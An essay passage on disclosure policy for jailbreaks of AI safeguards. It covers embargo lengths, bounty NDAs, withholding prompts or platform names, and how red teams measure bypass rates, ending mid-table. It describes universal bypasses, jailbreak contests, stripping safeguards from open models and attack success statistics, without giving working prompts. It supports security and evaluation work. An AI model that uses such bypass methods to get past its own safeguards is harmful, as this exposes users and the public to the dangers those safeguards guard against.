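Transluce wrote its disclosure policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testing. Transluce says this requirement means evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations. Two organisations could apparently both comply while choosing very different embargo periods.

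SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it. Its published principles give no embargo length. They deal mainly with reports on unreleased models, where the question is who decides what to leave out.

| Question | Transluce | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer hear before the public? | Generally for security vulnerabilities, case by case for behavioural flaws | Yes, it sees reports before publication |
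| How long can publication wait? | Generally up to 60 days for security vulnerabilities in public systems | No period given |
| What stays secret? | Dangerous detail, some test prompts, personal information | Dangerous detail, protected intellectual property, some test tasks |
| Can the developer remove unfavourable results? | Not addressed directly | No |

SecureBio will redact confidential business information that a developer points out in a report, but the developer can't use this right to hide poor performance. To decide which biological information is too dangerous to publish, SecureBio consults BioTIER (a reference set of requests that models should refuse) or experts from universities, civil society and governments. It also tells readers whether its redactions materially affect the report's conclusions, which is useful because they couldn't otherwise tell.

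Transluce's policy is stronger on deadlines, while SecureBio's is stronger on the developer's influence over the text. An evaluator could easily adopt both. Neither policy guarantees that the public will see enough to repeat a dangerous test, which is probably right for some tests.

### What waiting costs

While a finder keeps quiet, someone else may discover the same method. Suppose the chance of this is 5% each week, the weeks are independent, and the method keeps working throughout. The chance that at least one other person has found it after *d* days is then 1 − 0.95^(*d*/7). The table also gives the average number of days during which someone else would know the method, counting zero days if nobody else finds it.

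| Length of embargo | Chance that someone else finds the method | Average days in someone else's hands |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 28% | 7 |
| 60 days | 36% | 11 |
| 90 days | 48% | 24 |
| 180 days | 73% | 80 |
| 365 days | 93% | 238 |

Extending the embargo from 60 to 90 days adds 12 percentage points to the chance of rediscovery, but it roughly doubles the average time an attacker could use the method. Other people have more chances to find the method during a longer embargo, and anyone who finds it early has more time to exploit it.

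Nobody knows the true weekly rate of rediscovery. At 1% a week, the chance that someone else finds the same bypass would be about 8% after 60 days and 12% after 90. At 20%, it would be 85% and 94%. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in some models, so attackers may be likely to find a bypass but unlikely to find this one. In that case, keeping one method secret protects the public less than it seems to.

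The calculation mainly supports telling developers early and making them fix the problem quickly. It doesn't show that early publication is safer, because publishing a working method gives it to everyone at once. After A deploys an effective fix on day 2, waiting until day 60 adds little risk for A's users. The danger during those weeks is to users of B's and C's models, and of any other vulnerable model whose developer hasn't heard about the problem.

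#### The periods in use

Software companies and researchers commonly allow 90 days before disclosing a flaw, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. The article also says that Google and Microsoft quarrelled in 2015 when Google enforced that limit rigidly. The two leading AI developers also have policies for the flaws they find in other people's software.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to open-source programs and to closed-source programs that the company is authorised to study. According to VulnCheck, a security firm that considers parts of the policy contradictory, Anthropic aims to share details of a vulnerability after 90 days or after a patch. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched a public dashboard of its findings, VulnCheck counted ten that were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline.

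Deadlines are harder to keep when there are many findings. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Many of those projects depend on volunteers. A large AI company has far less excuse for taking three months to respond to one report about its own filter.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timetable. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without it if attackers are already using the flaw, if the vendor doesn't respond or act diligently, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest. OpenAI can also report the finding to organisations like CERT/CC and to government agencies.

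| Policy | What it covers | When a finding may become public |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Software flaws | 45 days after first contact, in most cases |
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in public AI systems | Generally within 60 days of notice |
| Anthropic, as a finder | Flaws in other people's software | After 90 days or a patch, as an aim |
| OpenAI, as a finder | Flaws in other people's software | No fixed period, usually with consent |
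| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Cybersecurity bypasses | After the finder coordinates the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, biology bounties | Universal bypasses in biology | Only with the company's express consent |

Mozilla's bounty programme appears to disclose vulnerabilities sooner. 0DIN's *Claude 4.5 Sonnet* lists 56 vulnerabilities in that model and an average "time to disclosure" of 16 days. If this measures the time from a report to its publication, it is about a quarter of Transluce's limit.

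Sixty days seems long enough for most fixes to hosted models. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of the government's order on Fable 5, and OpenAI fixed what CAISI found in one business day. Sinha and colleagues expect AI to need longer embargoes than ordinary software because many of its weaknesses are hard to fix. That is a good reason to give a developer time to block the reported method, but a fix for the whole class of weaknesses may never come.

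A developer may also decide against a fix. The Indian Express reports that the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a way past Claude's safeguards against hacking, and that it was still unfixed weeks later. Closing it might have stopped attackers, but might also have kept companies from testing their own defences. An embargo of any length would not resolve a disagreement over whether to fix the problem. Disclosing that the problem exists at least lets customers judge the developer's choice.

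### The NDAs in the biology bounties

In its announcement of the GPT-5.5 biology contest, OpenAI wrote, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." A "completion" is the model's answer. The announcement gave no end date or exceptions.

OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025), for the earlier contest on ChatGPT Agent, had the same sentence. When OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026, it kept the NDA but didn't restate what the NDA covered.

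Anthropic publishes a longer list. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, Anthropic forbids them to disclose:

- any bypass or vulnerability outside the programme, "even resolved ones"
- the test questions
- details of the classifiers and other safeguards
- information about the models they test
- the identity of other participants
- anything else related to the programme

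The restriction on resolved bypasses matters most because it continues after the usual reason for an embargo has gone. The terms are also one-sided, because participants need Anthropic's permission to publish their findings, while Anthropic may use, store, share or publish the data they submit indefinitely for safety research, model development and related purposes.

Researchers who bypass Anthropic's biology classifiers can't expect to publish their findings, but Anthropic gives outsiders more freedom in other areas. In its public security bounty, it "fully" supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, though it asks them to coordinate the timing and wait for written confirmation. Participants in the Fable 5 cyber programme may also publish bypasses of the cyber classifiers after agreeing on the timing.

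#### The case for secrecy

Neither company gives much explanation on its programme pages. Anthropic says that the NDA protects the programme's confidentiality. There are good reasons for secrecy, including the risk that a criminal will use a bypass before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that openly posting a powerful, unpatched bypass is unsafe.

The test questions need protection for longer than the bypasses do. A carefully chosen list of dangerous biological questions could guide someone who doesn't know what to ask. If the questions became public, developers could also train their models to refuse those particular questions, which would make the test easier to pass without making the models much safer. Details of the classifiers could also help attackers long after the company had fixed any one bypass.

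A bypass may remain dangerous after it is resolved. A's fix doesn't protect B's users if the method also works on B's model, and a slightly different version may work on A's next model. This is the best argument for Anthropic's rule. It justifies keeping the working prompts secret and warning B, but not stopping a participant from saying, a year later, that the safeguards failed and that the company took six weeks to fix them.

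*Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) relays the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that open programmes bring more diverse submissions, while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. The agency suggests a hybrid in which anyone can take part and trusted testers get extra access. A company could likewise set strict secrecy terms for the question set and looser ones for the general finding.

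#### The objections

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current NDAs protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. A successful universal bypass is embarrassing, particularly for a company that advertises how well its models withstand outside testing. If every finding stays secret, neither the public nor policymakers can learn how often the safeguards fail or how quickly the company repairs them.

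They also see a step backwards from software security, where researchers traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months but could still warn affected parties in private. Legal scholars have found that NDAs in software bounties are weakening that practice too. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme and helped make coordinated disclosure the norm, questions why a researcher would accept such terms, possibly without payment, "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

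For some people, the answer to her question is that participation is voluntary and a successful participant can earn tens of thousands of dollars. Her objection is stronger for a researcher who mainly wants the bypass fixed and has no equally clear way to report it without an NDA. That researcher has to choose between lasting silence under an NDA and a reporting channel with few guarantees, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many researchers publish on X instead.

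OpenAI's own conduct also weakens the case for total secrecy. When it finds flaws in other companies' software, it generally doesn't take part in their bounty programmes, and it reserves the right to publish without their consent. Since OpenAI wants to be able to expose an unresponsive vendor, it can hardly object in principle when researchers want the same. It could still reasonably have different rules for biological bypasses, which carry different risks from software flaws.

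In the GPT-5.6 System Card, OpenAI reported the UK AI Security Institute's universal bypasses without revealing how they worked. But a bounty participant who found an equivalent bypass would need OpenAI's permission to disclose it outside the company. The bypass also wouldn't normally appear in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, because OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to security flaws in its products but not to bypasses.

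#### Exceptions for governments and other developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the NDAs but limit what they cover. Companies could still keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period. Two exceptions would allow disclosure before publication to government institutions and to other developers whose models have the same weakness.

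The exception for developers is the easier one to justify. In the invented case, a finder who reports the malware method to A under a strict NDA may be unable to warn B. If B learns nothing for a year and the weekly chance of rediscovery is 5%, the chance that someone else will have found the method by then is 93%. A could legitimately worry that B, a competitor, would learn how A's classifiers work. The exception could therefore cover only the method and its results on B's model, and limit B to using the information for safety, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do among themselves.

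Companies have more reason to resist an exception for governments. After officials learned of a disputed bypass in June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models. A developer that fears a similar order may not want every participant to be free to report findings to a government. But a government may be more likely to overreact if it learns of findings only through rumours and partial reports than if it receives the full evidence. The exception could name a technical body, such as CAISI or the UK institute, and require the finder to send the developer's response along with the finding.

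Anthropic has already loosened similar terms in Project Glasswing, whose partners use its Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for this because most financial supervisors were outside the programme. According to Tech Brew, an Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality. The change shows that a company can revise such agreements without abandoning secrecy altogether. But it was probably an easier concession than the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, because the Glasswing findings concern flaws in software, while bounty findings reveal failures of Anthropic's own safeguards.

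### Open-weight models

An embargo is less useful for an open-weight model, because the method may keep working on downloaded copies however long the embargo lasts. Transluce is particularly willing to withhold dangerous details when nobody can feasibly patch the system.

The best time to report such a flaw is before the model is released, when the developer can still retrain it or delay the release. After release, Transluce's provision for notifying hosting platforms still matters because companies that host the model for others can put filters around it, though these don't cover copies that people run on their own computers.

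Keeping a bypass secret may also achieve less than it seems to. The Indian Express reports that people can now strip safeguards from open models with very little effort, and quotes the head of a security company as saying it takes only a phone. An attacker who can do this doesn't need a clever prompt. Withholding a bypass that works only on C's model would then protect few people, while publishing it could warn businesses not to rely on C's refusal training.

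The decision changes if the method also works on other systems. In the invented case, it worked in 6 of 50 attempts on C's model but in 41 of 50 on A's chatbot. Publishing it as a flaw in C's model would give attackers a method that works much more often on A's. The finder should therefore base the embargo on the hosted systems that developers can still repair, and decide separately whether any detail about the open model is too dangerous to release.

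Some people publish a bypass right away instead of reporting it privately. On August 6, 2025, for example, Pliny the Liberator announced on X a bypass of OpenAI's new gpt-oss open-weight models, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). OpenAI had tested the models' resistance to bypasses and had opened a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks.

### Publishing a result without the prompts

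A finder who decides to publish can still choose among several levels of detail.

| What the finder releases | What readers can learn | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of the bypass, the kind of harm and the dates | That the safeguards failed, and how long a fix took | A reason to search |
| Success rates and the number of systems tested | How reliable and widespread the method is | Some idea of how promising the search is |
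| The general type of method | Why the safeguards failed | A starting point, and sometimes enough to rebuild the method |
| Full prompts and answers | Everything needed to repeat the test | A working bypass, and perhaps dangerous instructions |

In 2025, researchers in Italy bypassed the safeguards of 31 AI systems with one kind of method. They published the result but withheld the prompts, so readers could learn the most important finding, that the weakness was widespread, without receiving ready-made attacks.

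The protection was limited because press coverage, including the article in The Indian Express, described the general idea. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, called the method just one example of a much larger family. When an idea is simple, an attacker who knows it may be able to write new prompts in an afternoon. Before they choose a title or speak to a journalist, researchers therefore need to decide whether the type of method is itself dangerous.

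Withholding the prompts also makes a result harder to check, because outsiders can't tell whether the prompts were representative or whether a grader mistook vague answers for harmful ones. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous test sets and sensitive findings about bypasses. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also calls on evaluators to state which risks they tested and the contexts to which the results apply.

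Researchers who report a bypass could withhold the prompts from the public and still publish the number of prompts and attempts, the dates, their definition of success and how they graded the answers. They could give the prompts to the affected developers and let an independent group repeat a sample of the tests. They may also have reasons to leave out the platforms' names, but readers would then lose information they would still have if only the prompts were withheld.

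In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal bypass but withheld it, a more secretive choice than he had made the year before. Withholding it kept the method from people who might misuse it, but an announcement alone can't show that a bypass is universal, or even that it works. It also doesn't lead to a fix unless the developer receives the method. The Indian Express notes that some people hoard new bypasses so that companies won't close them, and the public can't always tell a responsible finder from a hoarder.

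A finder can prove part of such a claim without revealing the method. For example, the finder can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file describing the method. It is practically impossible to substitute a different file later, so when the finder releases the original, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the file existed when the hash was published. The hash doesn't prove that the method works, so the finder would have to give the method to a developer or a trusted tester, who could run it on an agreed set of questions and publish the success rate.

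## Publishing results without naming the platforms

A tester who publishes a bypass can leave out which products it worked on. Readers then learn that a widely used system has failed, but not whether it is the one they use. Testers can withhold the names permanently, withhold them until the developers have fixed the problem, give each system a code name and publish its results separately, or publish only a pooled figure for all the systems.

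UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, published two well-known examples, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* in May 2024 and *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The others are public contests. The hacking conference DEF CON hosted one in 2023 against eight companies' models, and UK AISI and the testing company Gray Swan ran one in spring 2025 against 22 models.

| Practice | Closest real case | Hidden from readers | Reason given | Developers told? |
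|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names withheld for good | Trends Report, 2025 | The names behind all results, with no date for revealing them | To show trends, not compare companies | The institute says it works with them on fixes |
| Names withheld until a fix | None clear; nearest is the Gray Swan contest, 2025 | The models' names during the contest | None in the summary of results | Not stated |
| Code names with results per system | AISI's May 2024 results | Names and versions | None | Yes, each about its own model |
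| Pooled results only | DEF CON, 2023 | Which company's model gave which answer | A condition agreed with the companies | Yes, before publication |

Gray Swan (2025) kept the platforms anonymous until the contest ended, rather than until any safeguards were repaired. The anonymity was probably meant to keep the contest fair by stopping participants from concentrating on a brand they expected to be weak.

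Withholding a platform's name until a fix is ready may be rare because an embargo serves the same purpose, and after the fix the finder has less reason to hide the name. An early warning that names no platforms makes sense mainly when a weakness affects many systems and the public needs to know about it before all of them are fixed.

### The DEF CON contests

The organisers of the 2023 contest accepted anonymity to get the companies to take part. AI Village, a community of security and machine-learning specialists, began planning the event in 2022. According to its *Generative Red Team Recap*, a few developers were interested until ChatGPT came out that November and people began posting its failures online. The companies' technical staff still understood the idea, but their lawyers and communications staff did not, and by the end of January the organisers had decided to cancel.

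A successful trial with students in March and support from the White House revived the plan. The final negotiations added the conditions that the models be anonymous and that disclosure follow six months after the event, through a process like the one for software flaws.

Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI as the models' builders. The organisers hid only which model belonged to which company. In return, 2,244 people could attack the models without breaking anyone's terms of service, a permission unaffiliated researchers rarely get.

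OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces parts of the final report, which covers more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. The report studies the eight models as a class and acknowledges that analysis was harder because the data had no company labels and the systems weren't equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra layers of safeguards.

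All the partners, including the companies, received the report for review before its release. Some of its authors worked for Cohere or Google, which both had models in the contest, though they describe their analysis as independent. The missing labels may have helped keep it independent, because analysts can't easily favour their employer's model if they don't know which one it is.

Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, said in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". The article also reports that the final report would probably not be allowed to compare the companies' models, although most of the participants interviewed had noticed large differences between the models' safeguards.

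The next year's contest had one named target, the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo. In *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal and model response immediately after the event. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers took part, and representatives of OLMo's safety programme decided which findings justified a change to the model's documentation.

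The second contest also had a different purpose. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) explains that it focused on how people report flaws in one model, whereas the first looked for prompts that worked on several. Flaw reports need to name the model, because the panel has to compare each report with what the developer has promised. The second contest shows that a developer can accept full publicity, but one developer of an open model is easier to persuade than eight commercial rivals.

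### The AI Security Institute's anonymous results

The institute's May 2024 results cover five models that major companies had already released to the public. The institute called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and published safeguard results for all but Yellow. In one test, Green complied with more than a quarter of the institute's private set of harmful questions even without an attack. Under simple attacks, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The institute used a different attack for each model, so the results show that all four were vulnerable to attack, but not that any one method worked on more than one of them.

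The institute gave each developer detailed findings about its own model, but it didn't tell the public which versions it had tested or why it kept the models anonymous. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* described the models as four of the most used chatbots, whereas the institute had said only that the public already used them.

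The institute's Trends Report covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems and states, "We do not label specific models or companies." One chart compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal bypass of the first system's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for the second, called Model B. The institute defines a universal bypass as one that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model.

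The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The institute doesn't say that the two systems came from the same company, though a reader could easily assume so and conclude that one company had made its product 40 times harder to bypass. If the systems came from different companies, some of the gap may reflect a difference between developers. The institute found large differences of that kind among recent models. Basic, widely available bypasses worked on some, while others took experts many hours to bypass. Naming the two systems would show whether they came from the same company.

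According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the findings feed into the institute's daily work with AI companies, and the government published the report to strengthen transparency. Leaving out every name fits poorly with that aim. The institute does sometimes name models, as in its more recent findings on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

### What an average hides

Suppose a tester tries one method on five invented platforms and publishes only the average bypass rate.

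| | V | W | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | 2% | 3% | 4% | 60% | 71% | 28% |

The average, (2 + 3 + 4 + 60 + 71) ÷ 5 = 28%, is 24 percentage points above the rate of even the closest platform, X. If they saw only the average, V's customers would think their platform 14 times as easy to bypass as it is, and Z's customers would think theirs less than half as easy.

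Very different results can produce the same average. In the malware case invented earlier, the method worked in 82%, 44%, 12%, 0% and 0% of attempts on the five systems, which also averages about 28%. The average would be the same if all five platforms failed 28% of the time, but then the whole industry would have a problem. In the table above, two companies need to do urgent work.

The average can also improve while some users remain just as exposed. If Y cut its rate to 5%, the average would fall from 28% to 17%, but Z's users would be no safer. If Y and Z declined to take part in the next round, the average would fall to 3% even though no platform had fixed anything.

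An attacker who can try all five platforms will end up using Z, so for a dangerous subject the highest rate is a better measure of the risk to the public than the average. The totals from Gray Swan's contest have the same limitation. Participants succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, but that figure covers 22 models and 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, so one model could have failed far more often.

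The tester in the invented case could publish much more without naming the platforms. Reporting that three platforms had rates below 5% and two had rates of at least 60% would show readers that effective safeguards exist and that some companies lack them.

### How readers can identify a code-named system

Code names avoid the problem with averages, but separate results give readers more clues. If a chart shows that a platform code-named Z came out in March, and only one of the five companies released a model that month, readers can identify Z. They can also identify it if the tester mentions that Z accepts video and only one of the five products does.

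The AI Security Institute's charts contain such clues. The time axes in the Trends Report show each model's original release date. Another chart compares resistance to attack with scores on GPQA, a standard test of a model's abilities. Developers often publish their own GPQA scores, so a reader may be able to match some points to products.

The models in the 2024 results may be easier to identify because each kept the same colour throughout. The institute tested them partly on public material, including 83 hacking puzzles written for high-school students, and released the software it used to run the tests. At the time, an outsider could have run the same puzzles on every likely model and looked for the closest match. Random variation would have made some matches uncertain, and updates to the models would make this much harder now.

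Journalists and participants can also reveal platforms' names. Although the DEF CON models were anonymous, CyberScoop reported that NVIDIA's had more protections than others and that at least one model had few or no safeguards. That ruled out NVIDIA and left seven companies that could have supplied the model with few or no safeguards.

Naming only some of the platforms can reveal the others by elimination. If the tester in the invented case immediately named V, W and X to give them credit, readers who knew which five companies took part would also know that the other two were Y and Z. The tester therefore has to release all the names together or keep the list of participants secret.

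### Reasons to leave the names out

The most obvious reason to withhold the platforms' names is to protect the users of a system that the developer hasn't fixed. How much this protects them depends on what attackers already know. An attacker who has the method can try it on all five platforms. If two of them are weak and the attacker tries them in random order, finding a weak one takes two tries on average, one more than if the names were published.

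Withholding platform names gives more protection when the method is secret and each platform requires a different one. An attacker might then spend hours on V before giving up, but would start with Z if its name were published. Keeping the method secret still matters more, because an attacker who knows only that Z is weak still has to find a way in.

Anonymity can also persuade developers to take part. The best evidence is the 2023 contest, but CyberScoop credits the White House's involvement with convincing the companies, so anonymity may not have been enough alone. The companies were also under unusual pressure in the months after ChatGPT's release. The AI Security Institute says developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and based on real risks, and doesn't mention anonymity. The argument also applies only to testers who need a developer's cooperation,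 which excludes researchers who attack public products.

Leaving out the names may also keep attention on a weakness that all the systems share. A ranking makes it easy to blame the company at the bottom and ignore the rest, even if the one at the top is also vulnerable. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* warns against rewarding companies for a low number of reported failures, because the point is to get them to look for risks and deal with them. This is a good objection to comparing companies' own figures, since a company that tests less will usually find less. The objection is weaker when an outsider runs the same test on every platform, because no company can then improve its result by testing less.

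A ranking can also be unfair if the systems aren't comparable. At DEF CON, a company that supplied a bare research model would have looked careless beside one that supplied a finished product with several filters. The organisers could have published what each company had supplied, but many readers would have looked only at the ranking.

### Reasons to name them

Without names, buyers can't choose a safer product. They can't rely on a model's general quality either. In data from its contest with Gray Swan, the AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them, which a school or hospital can't see. A buyer who picked one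 of the five invented platforms at random would have a 40% chance of getting Y or Z.

The institute calls its evaluations reproducible, but outside researchers can't rerun a test on "the Green model" without first working out which model it is. Revealing the name years later may not help if the developer has changed the model since.

Careful developers also share the blame for other companies' failures. In announcing the Trends Report, the government said that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass and that protection "still varies across companies". A company whose safeguards took experts seven hours to bypass gets no public credit for its stronger protection. It could announce its own result if its agreement with the institute allowed this, but readers would have reason to distrust a company's report on itself.

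Finally, anonymity reduces the pressure to fix the problem. Cattell and colleagues cite the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft as an example of how money and media attention can shape public debate and potentially push companies to improve. An unnamed company escapes most of that pressure. It may still act on a private report, as OpenAI and Anthropic did during the institute's tests in 2025. Nobody seems to have measured whether unnamed companies fix bypasses more slowly, so this objection is based on a plausible guess about incentives.

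Naming companies is feasible, since FAR.AI already publishes a ranking that identifies the models. The best reason for withholding names is the danger to current users, which declines with time. Companies have probably replaced most of the models the institute tested in early 2024, so naming those models now would put few people at risk. It could still show which companies had the weakest safeguards then and whether they have improved since.

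### What an unnamed report still owes its readers

These arguments support withholding names for a limited time and for a stated reason. A report that withholds names should still meet five duties, but current policies require little of this. The table compares these duties with Transluce's disclosure policy.

| Duty | What Transluce's policy says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warn every affected developer privately | Generally yes for security vulnerabilities, case by case for behavioural flaws | Partly required |
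| Publish separate results for each system | Nothing | Inference |
| Give versions and test dates | Nothing | Inference |
| Explain why the names are missing | Nothing | Inference |
| Set a date or condition for naming | Nothing about names; a general 60-day limit on withholding a security vulnerability | Inference |

The AEF-1 standard leaves the contents of a disclosure policy largely to the evaluator. Transluce's policy doesn't mention withholding names, but one of its reasons for publishing a behavioural flaw without delay is that consumers could then pick safer products. This is also a reason to name the product, since consumers can't act on a warning about an unidentified one.

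#### Private notice

Private notice is more important when a report leaves out the names, because the makers of Z could read about an unnamed platform with a 71% bypass rate and assume it was a competitor's. The tester should also warn the makers of V, W and X, because the method sometimes works on those platforms.

#### Results, versions and dates

Results for each system should include the number of attempts, the definition of success and what the tester attacked, such as a finished chatbot or a bare model. Test dates are usually safe to publish, but an exact version number such as "4.2" may identify the product. The tester can instead publish the month of the test and state whether each version was the latest available, which would have answered Tech.eu's question in 2024.

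To show later that nobody swapped the code names, the tester can write the real names and exact versions in a file and publish its cryptographic hash, the short code described in the previous section. If readers know which five companies took part, there are only 120 ways (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) to match them to the code names. Someone who can guess the versions and the file's format could hash all 120 possible files and find the one that matches. Adding a long random string to the file before computing the hash prevents this.

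#### The reason and the date

The reason for withholding names should be specific enough for readers to judge. "Two developers have not yet deployed a fix" justifies a delay of weeks, while from "our contract forbids naming" readers learn that the developers had a say in what the tester could publish. Aiming to show trends explains why a report has no ranking, but it doesn't fully explain why the names can't appear in an appendix. SecureBio set a useful precedent by telling readers whether its redactions affect the conclusions. To meet that standard, the institute would have had to say whether the 40-fold gap was between two models from the same company or from different companies.

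A condition for naming platforms also needs a deadline, or a developer could stay anonymous by never fixing the problem. In the invented case, the tester could promise to name all five platforms after 60 days, or sooner if Y and Z have deployed fixes and the tester has checked them. If Z is still vulnerable on day 60, the tester can name it but keep the method secret. For an open-weight model, only the deadline makes sense, because no fix can reach every downloaded copy.

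## How red teams make their results comparable

Readers who know which platforms a tester attacked will compare the platforms, and will probably also compare figures from different testers. Those figures are often not comparable. Two red teams can test the same platform on the same day and report bypass rates of 2% and 64% without either team making a mistake.

### What two teams have to share

Two teams can compare their figures only if they test the same model version through the same access path, using the same harmful goals, number of attempts and judge of success.

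| Condition | What happens if the teams differ |
|---|---|
| Harmful goals | Filters catch some subjects and phrasings far more easily than others |
| Judge of success | One team counts any answer that isn't a refusal, the other only detailed, usable instructions |
| Number of attempts | The team that tries more often gets more successes out of the same weakness |
| Model version | The developer may have changed the model or its filters between the tests |
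| Access path | The public website and the developer interface can have different safeguards |

Every study reports a "success rate", so differences in how studies judge success are easy to overlook. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sometimes couldn't reproduce the rates that other researchers had published for the same attacks. They attribute this partly to newer models and partly to the lack of a standard definition of success. Depending on the study, an attack counts as successful if the model doesn't explicitly refuse, if it makes a real attempt to answer, or if the answer fulfils the harmful goal.

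The number of tries can matter even more. If a method works with probability *p* on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 2% per try, 50 tries give 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

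Repeated tries at the same question often aren't independent. Suppose a method gets answers to 2 of 100 harmful questions every time and never works on the other 98. Its success rate per try is 2%, but after 50 tries on each question it still gets answers to only two. Teams should therefore publish both the rate for a single try and the rate after a fixed number of tries, because readers can't reliably calculate one from the other.

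Researchers have been trying to standardise these conditions since at least 2024. HarmBench provided a common framework for comparing automated attacks, with specialised classifiers as judges. JailbreakBench added a fixed list of harmful behaviours, a shared judge and a public collection of attacks. StrongREJECT, from the same period, addressed answers that don't refuse but contain little that is useful, which a yes-or-no judge can count as successes. Each benchmark made its own users' results more comparable, but Maple and colleagues still find rates from different benchmarks hard to compare because the benchmarks differ in their goals, attacks, models and judges.

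### MLCommons and the Resilience Gap

MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI, measures how much worse a system behaves under attack than without one. It gives the system a set of harmful requests in plain form, then gives it the same requests altered by known attacks, and has the same judge assess both sets of answers. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers under attack

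A system that answers safely 95% of the time without attacks and 75% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that version 0.5 tested 39 text models. Under attack, their average share of safe answers fell by 19.81 points, and 35 of them got a lower safety grade. MLCommons also reports that none had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. The four that kept their grade may have changed too little to cross into another of the five grade bands. Five systems that accept images as well as text did worse, with an average fall of 25.27 points.

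The contributors come from universities and industry, and anyone can join the working groups or submit an attack. MLCommons also works with the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore and the country's media regulator, IMDA, on a Chinese-language version. People at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm co-authored version 1.0, which tested eight models, two of them from Google. To limit this conflict of interest, MLCommons chooses models mainly by recent download counts and includes at most one per company in each of two size classes.

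MLCommons's version 0.7 was a method for choosing attacks, and MLCommons said explicitly that it was not a benchmark release. Organisations had been testing against different informal collections of attacks and grouping them differently. The new scheme puts each attack in exactly one category according to how it works, so two teams can at least tell whether they covered the same kinds of attack. However, one team could still pick a strong attack from a category while the other picks a weak one.

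#### Why the gap shrank in version 1.0

Version 1.0, from October 2026, used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 subjects. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap in version 0.5 was 19.81 points, but Maple and colleagues warn against taking the drop as evidence that models had become much harder to bypass, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

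The choice of models had a large effect on the overall gap. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. MLCommons had selected ten models, but two, apparently both small, dropped out when a hosting service changed its offering. If those two had matched the other small models, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

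The gap can also mislead when the share of unsafe answers is already high without attacks.

| Subject | Unsafe without attacks | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
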